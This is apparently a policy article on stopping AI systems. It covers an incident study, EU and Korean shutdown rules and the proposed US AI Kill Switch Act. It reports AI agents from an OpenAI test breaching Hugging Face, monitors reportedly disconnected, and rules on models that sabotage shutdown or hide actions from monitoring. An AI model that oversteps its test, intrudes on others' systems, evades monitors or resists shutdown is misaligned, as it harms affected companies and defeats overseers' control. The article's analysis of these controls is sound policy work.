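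Casar also asked about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, which he says OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied. The answer matters for the planned controls because an automatic shutdown that depends on a monitor will fail if somebody disconnects the monitor, unless losing its signal also stops the run.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez looked for stops in a much larger set of cases, some 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. He had two language models from different companies classify the incidents independently, under rules he had fixed in advance. About 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept involved no stop.

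Perez also examined cases where a system could have been stopped but wasn't. Cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority to stop the system, while cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical capacity.

Yue's case fits this pattern because she had the right to stop the agent but couldn't do it from her phone. The OpenAI case fits less well. On 27 June, OpenAI had the authority to end the evaluation and, as far as its report indicates, the means, but the evaluation continued because staff misjudged the alert. Better technical controls would have helped only if they acted without waiting for staff.

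The 80% figure doesn't measure how often people fail to stop runaway agents, because many of the incidents involve other kinds of AI and successful stops are less likely to appear in public records. Suppose 1,000 agents go wrong. People stop 900 of them before they do any harm, and nobody reports those cases. Of the other 100, people stop 20 late and never stop 80. A database of only these 100 would show no stop in 80% of incidents, although people failed to stop only 8% of all the agents that went wrong.

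The classification can be wrong because a news report may leave out a stop, and a language model may then record that there was none. Using two models helps catch random errors, but both can make the same mistake if the report is incomplete or wrong. Even basic facts can be uncertain, as the accounts of Yue's emails show. Judging whether somebody could have stopped a system is harder still, because it depends on events that never happened. The difference between agents and other systems is therefore better treated as a pattern worth testing than as a precise measurement.

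### Stop requirements in Europe, Korea and the United States

Laws about stopping machines are much older than AI. In 1893, the US Congress required interstate railways to fit brakes that let the engineer control the whole train's speed. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements for stopping in only seven.

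The best-known legal rule on stopping AI systems is Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to stop it in a safe state with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure". The high-risk category includes many systems for hiring, credit and other sensitive decisions, as well as AI that serves a safety function in certain regulated products. An ordinary coding agent or email assistant usually falls outside it.

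The requirement doesn't apply yet. As The National Law Review reported in July 2026, an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to order companies to take a general-purpose model off the EU market or recall it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Such an order could end the sale of a dangerous model, but it doesn't stop a single run. It would also have had little effect on the model mainly responsible for the July intrusion, because that model was never on the market.

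Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of intelligent information services. According to Perez, this provision and the EU rule both treat stopping mainly as a technical feature and leave much of the procedure unspecified.

The United States has no federal law specifically about stopping AI systems. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required the capability for a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it. In June 2026, the federal government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including users the order didn't cover.

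### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would give the Department of Homeland Security a dedicated power to order certain companies to slow, suspend or shut down their AI systems. It would also require those companies to keep the ability to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

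Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned the company offering them at least $500 million in the previous year.
- Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident.
- The department would have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before ordering a slowdown or shutdown.
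- Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Republican Representative Brett Guthrie also supports requiring a kill switch. The article also reports that Oregon's governor ordered the state to consider a kill switch for certain AI systems it buys.

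The bill would require companies to report sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a model that hides its actions from monitoring, and harm such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage. It would probably not have covered the July incident that its sponsors cite, because it counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the intrusion began in a test. It also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and the model behind most of the activity was unreleased. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion, which may explain the mismatch.

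Critics doubt that a government order could work in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a policy research organisation, calls it "very unlikely" that officials could use the bill to resolve such intrusions immediately. He also warns that companies might meet the government's minimum standard and then stop competing on safety.

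The objection about speed is strong against the orders. A company could take 15 days to report, and the department would then have to consult other officials, whereas the agents breached Hugging Face over a weekend. But the objection doesn't apply to the duty to keep a working shutdown control, which a company could use without waiting for an order. The department's power would be more useful when a company refuses to stop a system or doesn't accept that it is dangerous. Whether Thierer's other warning proves right depends on how demanding the rules are, and the department would write them only after the bill became law.

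### What the rules leave undecided

None of the 40 instruments in Perez's survey fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may resume. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least require companies to keep forensic records.

A legal duty to "stop the system" can mean several things for an agent. In July, OpenAI stopped individual runs, then the evaluation, then the other uses of the model family, and finally a version it had missed. The agents had also used accounts and computers at other companies. A button that stopped one run would have met a narrow reading of the duty, but almost all of this activity would have continued. Perez proposes requiring a working stop at every point where someone can halt an agent, and emergency authority over the infrastructure agents run on.

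The phrase "safe state" in the EU rule is also hard to apply to agents. A factory machine may be safe once it stops moving, but if an agent is stopped after emailing forty customers and before updating the ledger, the outdated ledger causes trouble later. A regulator would have to decide whether the agent may update the ledger before stopping, and who must correct it if the agent can't.

The rules rarely specify who may decide to stop a run or how much evidence they need. Hugging Face had the best evidence of harm in mid-July but had no authority over the runs and didn't know whom to ask. Inside OpenAI, the team that had seen the message board in May was not the team making the decision in July. A company could meet a requirement for a stop button and still have this problem. Anthropic argues that it is too early to require particular forms of supervision, such as human approval for every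 action, and that rules should focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic has a stake in this because it sells agents and would have to follow such rules, but its finding that experienced users individually approve fewer actions and interrupt more often supports the argument, at least for software work.

Restarting needs rules too, and Perez points out that current provisions on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this step. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, after repairing the server, and agents reached the internet again the next day. By contrast, Anthropic's two models returned in stages after the June order, once the company had trained a filter against the weakness the government had cited.
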